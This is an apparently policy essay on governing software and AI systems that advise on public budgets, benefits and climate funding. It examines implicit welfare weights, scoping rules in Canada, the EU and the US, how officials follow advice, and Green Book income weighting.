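# Governing AI systems that advise on public budgets, benefits and climate spending

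## What these systems do and where they weigh one group against another

An advisory system is software that recommends how to allocate public money or services, and an official then accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. One such system scores a single person's request for an early benefit payment, while another proposes how to divide a whole country's budget. The techniques range from a short list of fixed rules to a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing). Because the money and services are limited, a recommendation that favours some people leaves less for others. Somewhere in the software, a gain to one group therefore counts for more than a gain to the other, or less, or the same. These affected groups may be defined by income, place, age, generation or another trait.

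Making recommendations is still a small part of what governments use AI for. According to OECD's *AI in public financial management*, finance ministries have mostly used AI to automate routine tasks and make forecasts, and have been wary of tools that suggest a course of action. OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* finds that current uses in social security are mainly answering clients, processing paperwork and detecting fraud. Finance ministries' wariness may not last. In June 2026 South Korea's budget ministry began to use AI in budget preparation, including to search for similar or duplicate programmes, according to 김 (2026) in *예산자료 검색·통계 분석 자동화…기획처 'AI 업무혁신' 시동*. By October the government planned to use AI all year round to find duplicate and inefficient programmes, according to 김 (2026) in *정부, 내년 예산 44.2조 지출효율화…AI로 중복·낭비 찾는다*. Next year's draft budget already contains 44.2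 trillion won of efficiency measures, so a tool that helps choose the next round could affect a lot of money.

### Scoring a claim for benefit

In the United Kingdom, someone who applies for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to cover bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model, trained on past requests with known outcomes, to estimate the probability that each new request is fraudulent. The model recommends high-risk requests for review by an employee, who looks at the evidence and approves or declines them. According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee sees no score and does not know that the model sent the case, because the department mixes high-risk requests with a control group.

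The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, of which it paid 1.4 million in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found the model about three times as effective at finding fraud as a random control sample. It also found that requests which the model flags and staff then approve take a median of one day longer to pay. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected, but he credited the department's wider controls with much larger indirect savings (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The department withholds the number of requests the model scores, but *Secretive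 DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch that draws on internal documents, puts it at almost a million a year. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes a trial of another model that picks existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

Some benefit software checks whether people qualify for help rather than looking for fraud. In Catalonia, a public consortium gives municipalities a tool that checks whether a household in arrears qualifies for a protected minimum of energy. The tool follows fixed rules, so the same inputs always produce the same answer, and it fills in the report that a social worker would otherwise compile by hand from several databases. According to the OECD, more than half of eligible households were thought to miss out before the tool existed, largely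 because of the paperwork.

### Proposing how to split a budget

Policy Priority Inference is a budget model from the Alan Turing Institute in London. UNDP's *Supercharging sustainable development with a new Policy Priority Tool from the Turing* reports its use in two Latin American countries through the United Nations Development Programme. Guerrero and Castaneda (2023) describe it as agent-based modelling, a type of AI in which many simulated actors respond to one another. A simulated central government gives money to agencies. The simulated officials learn as they go, with incomplete information and imperfect monitoring, and their use of the money raises or lowers development indicators. A planner can set goals for the indicators and look for a budget that moves them closer to those goals. *Policy priority inference* ran the model backwards for Mexico's federal government, using past changes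 in the indicators to infer the spending priorities that would have produced them, which nobody could observe directly.

A language model requires much less from its user, who types in the budget and the spending areas and gets back a split. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which four commercial models (Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok) divided a hypothetical social budget across twelve areas for Spain and for Germany, and no ministry acted on the answers.

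In 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT short spreadsheet descriptions of humanities grants and used its replies to help choose which ones to cancel. A federal judge found the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026. The government had argued, in effect, that it was not directly responsible for the result because it had used the software, but the judge called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", as quoted in PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

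### Ranking places for climate money

California's CalEnviroScreen index scores each census tract, a small statistical neighbourhood, by combining measures of pollution with social and economic measures of how vulnerable the residents are. The index doesn't award grants itself, but tracts in the top 25% count as "disadvantaged" and can receive priority investment from the state's climate programme. *Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024) reports that $8.1 billion of the programme's roughly $11 billion went to projects that benefit disadvantaged communities and other priority populations. It also cites an analysis of 2,007 tracts, according to which the label itself raised a tract's funding by 104%, or $2.08 billion in total over four years.

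### Five places where a value judgement gets in

The largest judgement is often the choice of target, meaning what the software predicts or tries to increase. Nevada used to direct extra school aid by a formula based on income. It then switched to a commercial score that predicts which students will fail to graduate, and the number of students who qualified fell from 288,000 to 63,000, as Le and Espinoza recount. The number fell because the state had changed its definition of need, not because families had become richer. The British and Catalan benefit tools also have different targets, since the British tool looks for people who should not receive money and the Catalan tool looks for people who should. With a language model, the prompt sets the target. DOGE's prompt asked for a yes or no on whether each project related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to the ruling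 as quoted by Techdirt (2026). That test ignores a project's scholarly worth and treats a passing connection to DEI the same as a central one.

These systems also rely on data that stands in for what the agency cannot observe, such as need or fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported to the benefits agency. The two figures matched for people with a steady wage but differed for people with seasonal or casual work, and the scheme treated the difference as a debt. The OECD counts 470,000 incorrect notices worth €775 million. It classes Robodebt as automated decision-making, not AI, though the fault would have been the same in either. A less obvious stand-in appears in the fairness assessment of the British advances model,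 which counts a referral as correct if an employee then refuses payment. The assessment therefore uses the employee's judgement in place of proven fraud.

The formula also contains weights, which are visible if the agency publishes them, but they can be hidden in how the parts combine. CalEnviroScreen, California's screening tool, gives a higher score to a tract with several burdens than to a tract with one. CEJST, a federal screening tool from the Biden years, labelled a tract disadvantaged if it met any one of eight thresholds, such as those for health, housing or transport. A tract that met all eight got the same label as a tract that met one, so once a tract met one threshold, the other seven had no weight. Le and Espinoza argue that this could leave communities of color underrepresented compared with California's method.

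Because a threshold determines how each score is treated, two Californian tracts on either side of the 25% line may have almost identical air and incomes, yet only one gets the label. The trade-off between groups is more direct in the advances model. Lowering the threshold helps staff catch more fraud but makes more honest claimants wait for money they need for bills, while raising it has the opposite effect. The public record does not include the probability at which a request becomes high risk.

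The last group is people missing from the data. If an agency measures homelessness by shelter use, people who avoid shelters because they feel unsafe there have no recorded need, and changing the formula's weights cannot help them. Missing data also limits audits. Universal Credit claimants may skip questions about characteristics such as race, religion and disability, and too few of those whom the model flagged had answered. DWP could therefore test only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects.

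An auditor who reads only the formula will catch the third of these and perhaps the threshold. That auditor would have missed Nevada's shift, because only the target changed.

### Welfare weights in a small example

A system might have to rank two projects of equal cost. Project A gives £100 to each of 1,000 poorer households, and Project B gives the same amount to each of 1,000 richer households.

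Projects A and B each produce gains of £100,000, but A's go to poorer households and B's to richer ones. Ranking them requires a welfare weight, the number by which a gain to one group is multiplied before it is compared with a gain to another. If the weight for richer households is 1 and the responsible authority has declared in advance that a gain to a poorer household counts double, the weight for poorer households is 2. Project A is then worth £200,000 and B £100,000, so the system should rank A first. An authority that adds up the pounds without declaring a weight is still giving both groups a weight of 1.

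Suppose the system puts B first. That ranking makes sense only if a gain to a poorer household counts for less than a gain to a richer one, whatever weight the authority declared. The implicit weight is the welfare weight that would produce the system's actual recommendations, whether or not anyone chose it. One ranking shows only that this weight is below 1. Raising the payment in project A a little at a time until the order flips would give its value. If the order flips at £160, the system is treating £160 for a poorer household as equal to £100 for a richer one, so the implicit weight is 100 ÷ 160, or 0.625. Real systems seldom allow such a clean comparison. A weight like this could arise unintentionally if, for example, the developers trained the system to predict which projects would finish on time, and projects in richer districts usually had.

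The advances model also has an implicit weight, between taxpayers and the honest claimants it flags by mistake. For taxpayers, Schofield's figures give less than £5.0 million from about 7,000 rejected requests, or at most about £715 per request. Calculating the weight also requires the number of honest claimants who waited and some value for the wait, but neither the letter nor the 2025 fairness assessment gives that number. In July 2026 the department sent the committee a further assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the committee lists as DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

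### Two existing tools, and what each one misses

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured account of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards, which an agency writes before using the system and updates afterwards. It is modelled on the environmental impact statement, which American law has required for major federal projects since 1970. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, set out a version for algorithms used by public agencies. It was meant to make agencies accountable by letting people outside them learn that a system exists and question it before the agency relies on it. Canada soon made an assessment compulsory for many automated decisions in its federal departments, using a questionnaire whose score determines the safeguards. Such assessments mainly cover risk, including whether a wrong decision could damage someone's rights, health or income, and whether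 anyone could reverse it. They seldom cover how a system weighs a gain to one group against a gain to another, so a system can pass every question about individual harm while steadily directing money towards richer people.

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's gains and losses in money terms, usually summed over everyone affected. The French engineer Jules Dupuit worked out the core of it in 1844, to measure what a road or bridge was worth to the public beyond the tolls it brought in. It became routine in the United States after the Flood Control Act of 1936, which supported federal flood works if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the costs. That rule gives everybody a welfare weight of 1. Economists later objected that a pound is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one, and derived weights from how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. Their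 work supplies the theory that impact assessment lacks, but they developed it for an analyst assessing a single project, such as a dam, with one table of gains and losses and a column of weights that a colleague can check. A scoring model makes hundreds of thousands of small recommendations and has no such column. The weights it gives different groups depend on its target, data and threshold, and can change whenever the agency retrains it.

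Officials who set rules for these systems therefore have to decide what to audit, what to disclose and what to leave open to challenge, and the advances model shows why those choices matter. The UK's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens after Brexit, examined confidential data about the model. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it accepted that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and took no further action. Yet DWP had found that the model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, although staff upheld those referrals no more often, and had promised to retrain it. Both findings can be true, because other facts about a claim may correlate with nationality. Auditing only the model's inputs would therefore miss a gap in its recommendations that should be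 explained. Claimants cannot audit either the inputs or the recommendations, and DWP withholds the model's architecture and the description of its training data. They can appeal against a refusal in the usual way, but DWP offers no separate process for disputing the model.

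## Deciding which systems need review

An agency cannot audit every spreadsheet and chatbot that its staff consult, so rules for advisory systems must specify which ones they cover. Canada, the European Union and the US federal government each set that boundary differently. Three kinds of system show how much the choice matters: a benefit scorer like the British model for Universal Credit advances, a budget adviser that proposes how to divide money between programmes, and a climate index like California's CalEnviroScreen. Britain and California are outside all three regimes, so the comparison below considers how each regime would treat systems of these types.

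### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets this requirement for "administrative decisions", which officials make under legal powers and which affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope even if it only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, and even if it does not use AI. Software that only applies a criterion written in law, such as a minimum age of 18, is out of scope. Some entire institutions are also out of scope, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's main child benefit.

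The questionnaire then sorts the systems that are in scope. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department adds up its risk points to get a raw score. If it has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points, it takes 15% off the raw score, and otherwise the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level:

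| Share of maximum score | Level | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate |
| 51–75% | III | High |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high |

PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows how the scoring works on a real system. PSPC, the federal procurement department, also handles public servants' pay, and it was building an AI assistant to advise staff on pay cases more than a year old. The assistant got 2 points for contributing to decisions without making them, 4 for exercising judgement and 3 for serving vulnerable clients. The other answers brought the raw score to 54. The department used an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, with maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. PSPC's 38 mitigation points were 83% of the maximum, enough for a 15% deduction from the raw score. That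 left 45.9, which PSPC reported as 46. This is 36.5% of 126, or Level II.

The deduction made no difference there, because 54 out of 126 is also Level II. It can matter a good deal near a boundary. Suppose a system has a raw score of 90 out of 169 on the current questionnaire, which is 53%, or Level III. With 61 of the 77 mitigation points, it stays at Level III. A 62nd point takes the mitigation score past 80%, which reduces the system's score to 76.5 and moves it to Level II. Under the 2023 text of the directive, Level III systems need a human to make the final decision and approval from the department's most senior official, but Level II systems need neither. One more favourable answer about consultation or record-keeping could therefore remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision.

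An auditor should also check which questions the department couldn't answer. The instructions tell staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that has never looked into a risk scores better than one that has found it.

The scoring also gives more weight to personal data than to money. Questions about data can add 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for all the questions about impact. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) covers reversibility, the duration of the effects and the proportion of clients subject to the system, but none of the risk questions covers how much money the recommendations move. The proportion of clients is a poor substitute, since a system that covers every client of a tiny programme could move less money than one that covers a tenth of the clients of a huge programme.

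The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning tool that prioritises the recalculation of benefit claims show a raw score of 30, which puts the tool at Level I, the bottom of this scale. At that level, the department did not need peer review or have to notify claimants. A score of 30 is just under 24% of the older maximum of 126, so a few more points would have put the tool in Level II, where both are required. The tool's ordering still determines who waits for a correction, even though ordering a queue may well be low-risk work.

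### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III rather than assigning points. One entry covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Pavlidis and Kastanas, 2025) counts social benefits among the sensitive areas in which the Act places duties on both the public bodies that use such systems and the companies that build them.

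Article 6 exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. However, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their finances, reliability or behaviour.

That exception to the exemption has a big effect on benefit systems. Estimating how likely a named claimant is to be dishonest is profiling, so a fraud-scoring system remains high-risk, even though its developer might describe the score as preparation for an employee who looks at the evidence afterwards. The developer of a tool that summarises documents has a better case. Veterans Affairs Canada has one that condenses medical and service records for staff who decide disability claims. It neither determines eligibility nor replaces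 human judgement, according to the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026), but Canada still required the assessment. In the EU, its developer could argue for the exemption, and the outcome would depend on whether the summary evaluates the veteran or only organises the file.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The European Commission had wanted to tie the date to the availability of technical standards. The Council and the Parliament insisted on a fixed date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

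Systems already on the market when the new duties begin come under them only if their design later changes significantly, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. An agency that buys a benefit scorer next year and leaves its design alone could therefore run it for more than two years after the duties begin without having to meet them. Routine retraining may not count as a design change. Canada's guide similarly exempts retraining that does not significantly affect how a model works. Yet retraining can shift the implicit weights without changing what an engineer would call functionality.

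### The American "principal basis" test

US agencies follow memo M-25-21 from the White House budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memo defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, health and access to government programmes. A system can qualify with or without human oversight. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact when they meet the principal-basis condition, including deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit and detecting fraud against government services.

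An agency can rebut that presumption by having an official explain in writing to its chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition, and by publishing a summary. The memo gives no measure of "principal", so an agency could call a score principal because staff nearly always follow it, or not principal because they also read the file.

High-impact systems need testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators and a route to human review. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place, and had to stop using any system that fell short. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or get in the way of critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions. Canada's rules on pilots are stricter and cover any pilot whose output contributes to decisions about real clients.

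When the deadline came, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and exempted four others by retiring them or moving them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor reported no active systems out of compliance. The State Department gave no information on appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor published an updated inventory. Health and Human Services matters most for benefits because it oversees the large public health insurance programmes.

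The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled an AI records system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one of its laboratories, the only deployed uses it had classed as high-impact. These changes may be correct, since a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for deciding anybody's rights. But each agency decided for itself whether its systems needed the work required of high-impact systems, and it did so as the deadline arrived. An auditor would want to see the written reason for each change and a sample of what staff used the tool for.

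### Three systems under three regimes

| System | Canada | EU AI Act | US memo M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit scorer | Covered, possibly at the lowest level | High-risk, because it profiles claimants | Presumed high-impact if its output is a principal basis |
| Budget adviser | Outside, with voluntary compliance suggested | No listed use fits | Outside, unless it picks out particular recipients |
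| Climate index | Covered if it helps to assess a grant application and the law does not fix the formula | No listed use fits | Outside if people wrote all its rules |

The benefit scorer is an easy case, although an American agency using the British version could dispute whether it needs review. British reviewers do not see the score, so it is clearly the basis for checking a request but arguably not for refusing it.

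An AI system that advises on budgets falls outside the Canadian and EU rules because it affects groups and not a named person. Canada's directive covers decisions about a "client", meaning an individual or a business, and a proposal to move money from one programme to another has no client. The EU's entry on benefits covers the eligibility of natural persons. The American definition is a little wider because it includes effects on an "entity", which could be a charity or a city. Whether it covers a language model could therefore depend on what staff ask. The model is probably not covered if they ask how much to spend on humanities grants. But if they ask which grants to cancel, as DOGE staff did with ChatGPT, each grant holder is an entity that stands to lose access to a programme, and the model's yes or no would probably qualify as a principal basis for the decision.

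CEJST, the Biden-era climate screening index, applied thresholds that people had written, and both the American memo and the EU Act exclude software that runs only on human-defined rules. If an agency replaced those thresholds with a machine learning model, the index would count as AI, but it would remain off the EU's list because it would still rank places. In Canada, the original index could be in scope if officers used it to assess a grant application. If they used it only to map priority areas, the link to a client's rights would be much weaker.

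Excluding fixed rules also has a downside for individuals. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple averaging rule, so it would probably fall outside the American and European definitions of AI. Canada's wider definition would probably cover it, because the averaging replaced an official's judgement and was not laid down in legislation.

There is a good reason to treat policy choices differently from individual decisions: a legislature votes on a budget, ministers answer for it, and nobody can hold a separate hearing for each of the millions of people it affects. Courts in many countries draw this distinction on much the same grounds. But the legislature sees only a proposed sum for each programme, so it cannot scrutinise the weights that led software to favour one over another. A resident of a tract just below the cut-off also has no letter to appeal against, unlike a claimant who is refused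 an advance.

The gap is hard to defend given the amounts of money involved. The British advances model directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, while California's "disadvantaged" label shifted an estimated $2.08 billion in four. All three regimes would cover the first kind of system, but two of them probably wouldn't cover the second.

### Whether advice needs less control than a decision

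Agencies often justify light review by pointing out that the system only advises. An official may know things the software does not, can reject a bad recommendation and is accountable for the result. If officials really exercise this judgment, an error in the software does less harm than it would in a fully automatic system.

Canada found it hard to write a rule that distinguishes systems that advise on decisions from systems that make them. An earlier version of its directive covered systems that "recommend or make" a decision. In the Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation*, officials acknowledged that the difference between the two was unclear and had confused departments. They proposed replacing "recommend" with "support" to make clear that the directive covers any system that influences the decision. The 2023 text instead covers systems used to make a decision "or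 a related assessment about a client".

How much protection the official provides varies in practice. From 2014, Poland's job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three categories, and people in the last category got very little help. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to research published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The researchers attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of supervisors. In an experiment involving budget choices, participants also moved towards the bias of the model they consulted.

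Other officials have followed software advice less readily. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval, which is good evidence that a human check can work. In Kentucky's courts, Megan Stevenson (2018) found that a risk score initially changed how judges set bail, but the effect faded as they returned to their old habits. The rate at which officials follow advice in the first month may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the third year.

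A low rate of departure may mean that staff are rubber-stamping the advice or that the advice is good. Suppose a scorer recommends refusing 100 claims and staff who see the recommendation refuse 98, a departure rate of 2%. If other staff, given the same files without the recommendation, would have refused 97, the advice changed about one outcome. If they would have refused only 60, it changed 38. The departure rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the system comes close to making the decision itself.

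An agency can find out which kind it has by giving a random sample of files to staff who do not see the recommendation. The British department already does part of this through its blind reviews and control group. These keep the score from influencing the decision to refuse, but they do nothing about the delay, which the referral causes before any employee has exercised judgement. An auditor should measure departures from the recommendation at the step where the harm occurs.

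Most agencies would first have to start recording when a human overrides a system. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft, proposed that departments document each override and use the findings to correct problems. Without such records, an agency can show who is formally responsible for the final decision, but not how often that person departs from the system's advice.

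European privacy law has moved some way towards judging advice by its effect. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) describes automated decision-making in the usual way, as decision-making without human involvement. On that reading, a company that only supplies a score does not make a decision.

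Mondaq's *Algorithmic Scoring and the CJEU Decision on SHUFA* describes a case in which a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only assisted its customers, who made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank might not know how the score was produced, and the agency, which did know, would owe the applicant nothing.

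The case was about credit, but the same regulation binds public authorities, and a benefits agency whose staff draw strongly on a score is in a similar position to the bank. The ruling also applies now, rather than from December 2027. But the court set no percentage for "strongly" and left the facts to the German court that had referred the case. The regulation also protects only people whose personal data a system processes, so it does not protect the residents of a badly ranked district.

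### A test for scope

A better rule would be based on the effects of a system's recommendations, regardless of whether the software counts as AI or whether the people affected can be individually identified. Four facts are enough to decide whether most systems need review.

The first is the money moved, meaning the yearly sum that would go elsewhere if the recommendations changed. This is neither the price of the software nor the whole budget of the programme. The British model, for example, directly affects only a tiny part of what the department pays out in advances. The number of people affected should include everyone who gains or loses, not only those the system flags. For an index, that means residents on both sides of the cut-off.

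The next factor is how often officials depart from the advice, preferably measured by comparing their decisions with those of staff who have not seen it. An agency that has not measured this should have to assume that officials follow every recommendation. This reverses Canada's instruction on unknown answers and gives the agency a reason to find out. Reversibility depends on whether and how soon someone can correct a wrong outcome in practice. A flood barrier is hard to move once it is built. An agency can pay a wrongly refused advance the following week, but the claimant may have missed the rent by then.

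A national authority might combine the four factors like this. Systems that move more than £100 million a year or affect more than 100,000 people start in the top tier. Those that move more than £1 million a year or affect more than 1,000 people start in the middle tier, and the rest start in the bottom tier. A system goes up a tier if its effects are hard to reverse. It comes down a tier only if a blind comparison shows that its advice changes few outcomes. These figures are illustrative, and a small municipality would need lower ones.

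Under this test, the climate index starts in the top tier because the Californian label moved about $520 million a year. A budget adviser for a national government would nearly always be in the top tier too. The British benefit scorer would also be there because Big Brother Watch estimates that it scores almost a million requests a year, although its direct savings alone would put it in the middle tier at most. The department could argue for a lower tier if it published how often staff uphold the model's referrals compared with the control group, but it would have to address the delays separately.

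Such a wide scope could overwhelm reviewers, and the American experience gives some support to this concern. One department had 90 high-impact uses deployed, and other agencies had still not finished after a year's notice, even though similar requirements had existed under the previous administration since March 2024. If every spreadsheet formula that moves a little money needed a full review, staff would learn to fill in the forms without thinking, and the few dangerous systems would get no more attention than the rest.

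Tiered duties would address most of this problem. In the lowest tier, an agency would only have to publish a short entry naming the system, its target and the official responsible for it. The middle tier would add an impact assessment and a test of who gains and loses. Only the top tier would also require declared weights, a measurement of the implicit weights and review by an outside body. Canada already scales its requirements by level, with no peer review at Level I and review by at least two experts at Level IV.

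Tiers give agencies a reason to seek a low rating, as the 62nd mitigation point and the relabelled American systems suggest. An agency should therefore publish the four figures along with the tier. Each year, someone who did not build the systems should recheck a random sample of those in the bottom tier. The agency should also recalculate the figures after every retraining, even when the developer regards the system as unchanged.

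## Setting the weights in advance

Under the tiers proposed above, an authority would have to declare welfare weights for its largest advisory systems. It could use an existing formula that calculates a group's weight from its income. British guidance on cost-benefit analysis includes this formula, and US guidance briefly did too, but economists disagree sharply about whether anyone should use it.

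### From income to a weight

The formula assumes that an extra pound matters less to people who already have more money. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Utility is how well off someone is, and marginal utility is how much one more pound adds to it.

Turning the idea into a number requires an assumption about how fast the value of a pound falls. The usual one is that a 1% rise in income lowers marginal utility by the same percentage whether the household starts out rich or poor. That percentage is the elasticity of marginal utility, written ε. If y is income, the utility function that behaves this way is

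u(y) = y^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε), or u(y) = ln y when ε = 1

Differentiating either version gives a marginal utility of y^(−ε). One pound for a group therefore adds (group income)^(−ε), and one pound for somebody on a reference income, usually the national median, adds (reference income)^(−ε). Dividing the first by the second gives the welfare weight:

w = (reference income ÷ group income)^ε

Suppose households in group L have an income of £15,000, those in group H have £45,000, and the reference income is £30,000. L's income is half the reference, so at ε = 1.3 its weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46. H's weight is (2/3)^1.3, or about 0.59. An extra £100 then counts as £246 if it goes to an L household and £59 if it goes to an H household. An H household would have to gain £417 to match £100 for an L household.

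| ε | Weight of L | Weight of H | L's weight ÷ H's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.59 | 4.17 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.57 | 4.66 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.44 | 9.00 |

The top row shows ordinary unweighted analysis. The last column depends only on ε and the two groups' incomes, because the reference income cancels out. The reference income still matters when somebody compares weighted gains with an unweighted cost. Raising it from £30,000 to £35,000 would not change the ranking of L and H, but it would make every project look 22% better value at ε = 1.3, so an auditor should check how the reference income was chosen.

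Economists estimate ε from choices, such as saving or buying insurance, in which people trade money when they are richer against money when they are poorer. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0, from a recent analysis that pooled such studies. With that range, the ratio for L and H is between 3.7 and 9.

### Twenty years of official guidance

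Britain's finance ministry, the Treasury, publishes the Green Book, which departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. The 2003 edition described income weights based on the assumption that doubling someone's income halves the value of their next pound (ε = 1). The 2018 edition raised ε to 1.3. The current edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, published that February, keeps this figure and uses median incomes adjusted for household size and make-up. Analysts may apply the weights but must also show the unweighted figures, and ministers or other decision makers do the balancing.

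The Treasury has not settled on one ε for all purposes. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting, or marking down future gains, assumes 1.0 although it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The Treasury also reviewed its discount rate in the *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026*.

The Green Book also tells analysts to use benefit-cost ratios only to compare options that serve the same objective. Software that divides money between, say, housing and job training compares programmes with different objectives, so a department cannot feed it Green Book ratios and treat the resulting ranking as following the official method.

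The American equivalent is Circular A-4, the guidance on analysing regulations from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its 2003 text gave every dollar the same weight in the main analysis. The revision, OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), let agencies use income weights with ε at 1.4, and put the formula in a footnote. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded it in 2025, restoring the 2003 text. While at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024, Acland worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

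An American agency that had tied its software to the circular could therefore have moved ε from 0 to 1.4 and back in under two years. In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not …* (2024), the economist Kip Viscusi recalls telling a conference in 2023 that any Republican or centrist Democratic administration would remove the weights.

### Four rules an authority could declare

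Instead of using income weights, an authority could give every pound the same weight, put the worst-off group first, or publish the gains to each group and leave ministers to judge. This decision can change which programme is chosen. Suppose two programmes cost the same, but one gives £100 to each of 1,000 L households and the other gives £350 to each of 1,000 H households.

| Rule | Value of the L programme | Value of the H programme | Ranked first |
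|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on money | £100,000 | £350,000 | H |
| Income weights, ε = 1 | £200,000 | £233,000 | H |
| Income weights, ε = 1.3 | £246,000 | £207,000 | L |
| Income weights, ε = 1.4 | £264,000 | £198,000 | L |
| Priority to the worst off | Any gain to L comes first | Counts only to break a tie | L |
| Table of gains by group | £100,000 to L | £350,000 to H | Ministers decide |

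The order reverses when ε passes 1.14. The Green Book calls such a figure a switching value. It makes the decision easier because ministers only have to agree whether ε is above or below 1.14.

Weighting everyone's money equally produces the largest total gain, which a government can then share out through taxes and benefits. The rule is also easy to check and hard to manipulate in favour of one group. In practice, it need not hurt poorer people. Viscusi and a colleague studied 150 American hazardous waste sites and found that choosing clean-ups by an ordinary cost-benefit test would have cost less than the environmental agency's practice, protected more people and particularly helped minorities. This was because the agency had been spending money on hypothetical risks at sites where few people lived or might ever live, whereas the test was based on the number of people actually exposed.

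The main attraction of income weights is consistency. The same number applies to every programme, so a poor household in a flood scheme counts the same as a poor household in a bus subsidy, regardless of which group lobbies more effectively. The number also has some evidence behind it, unlike most weights hidden in software.

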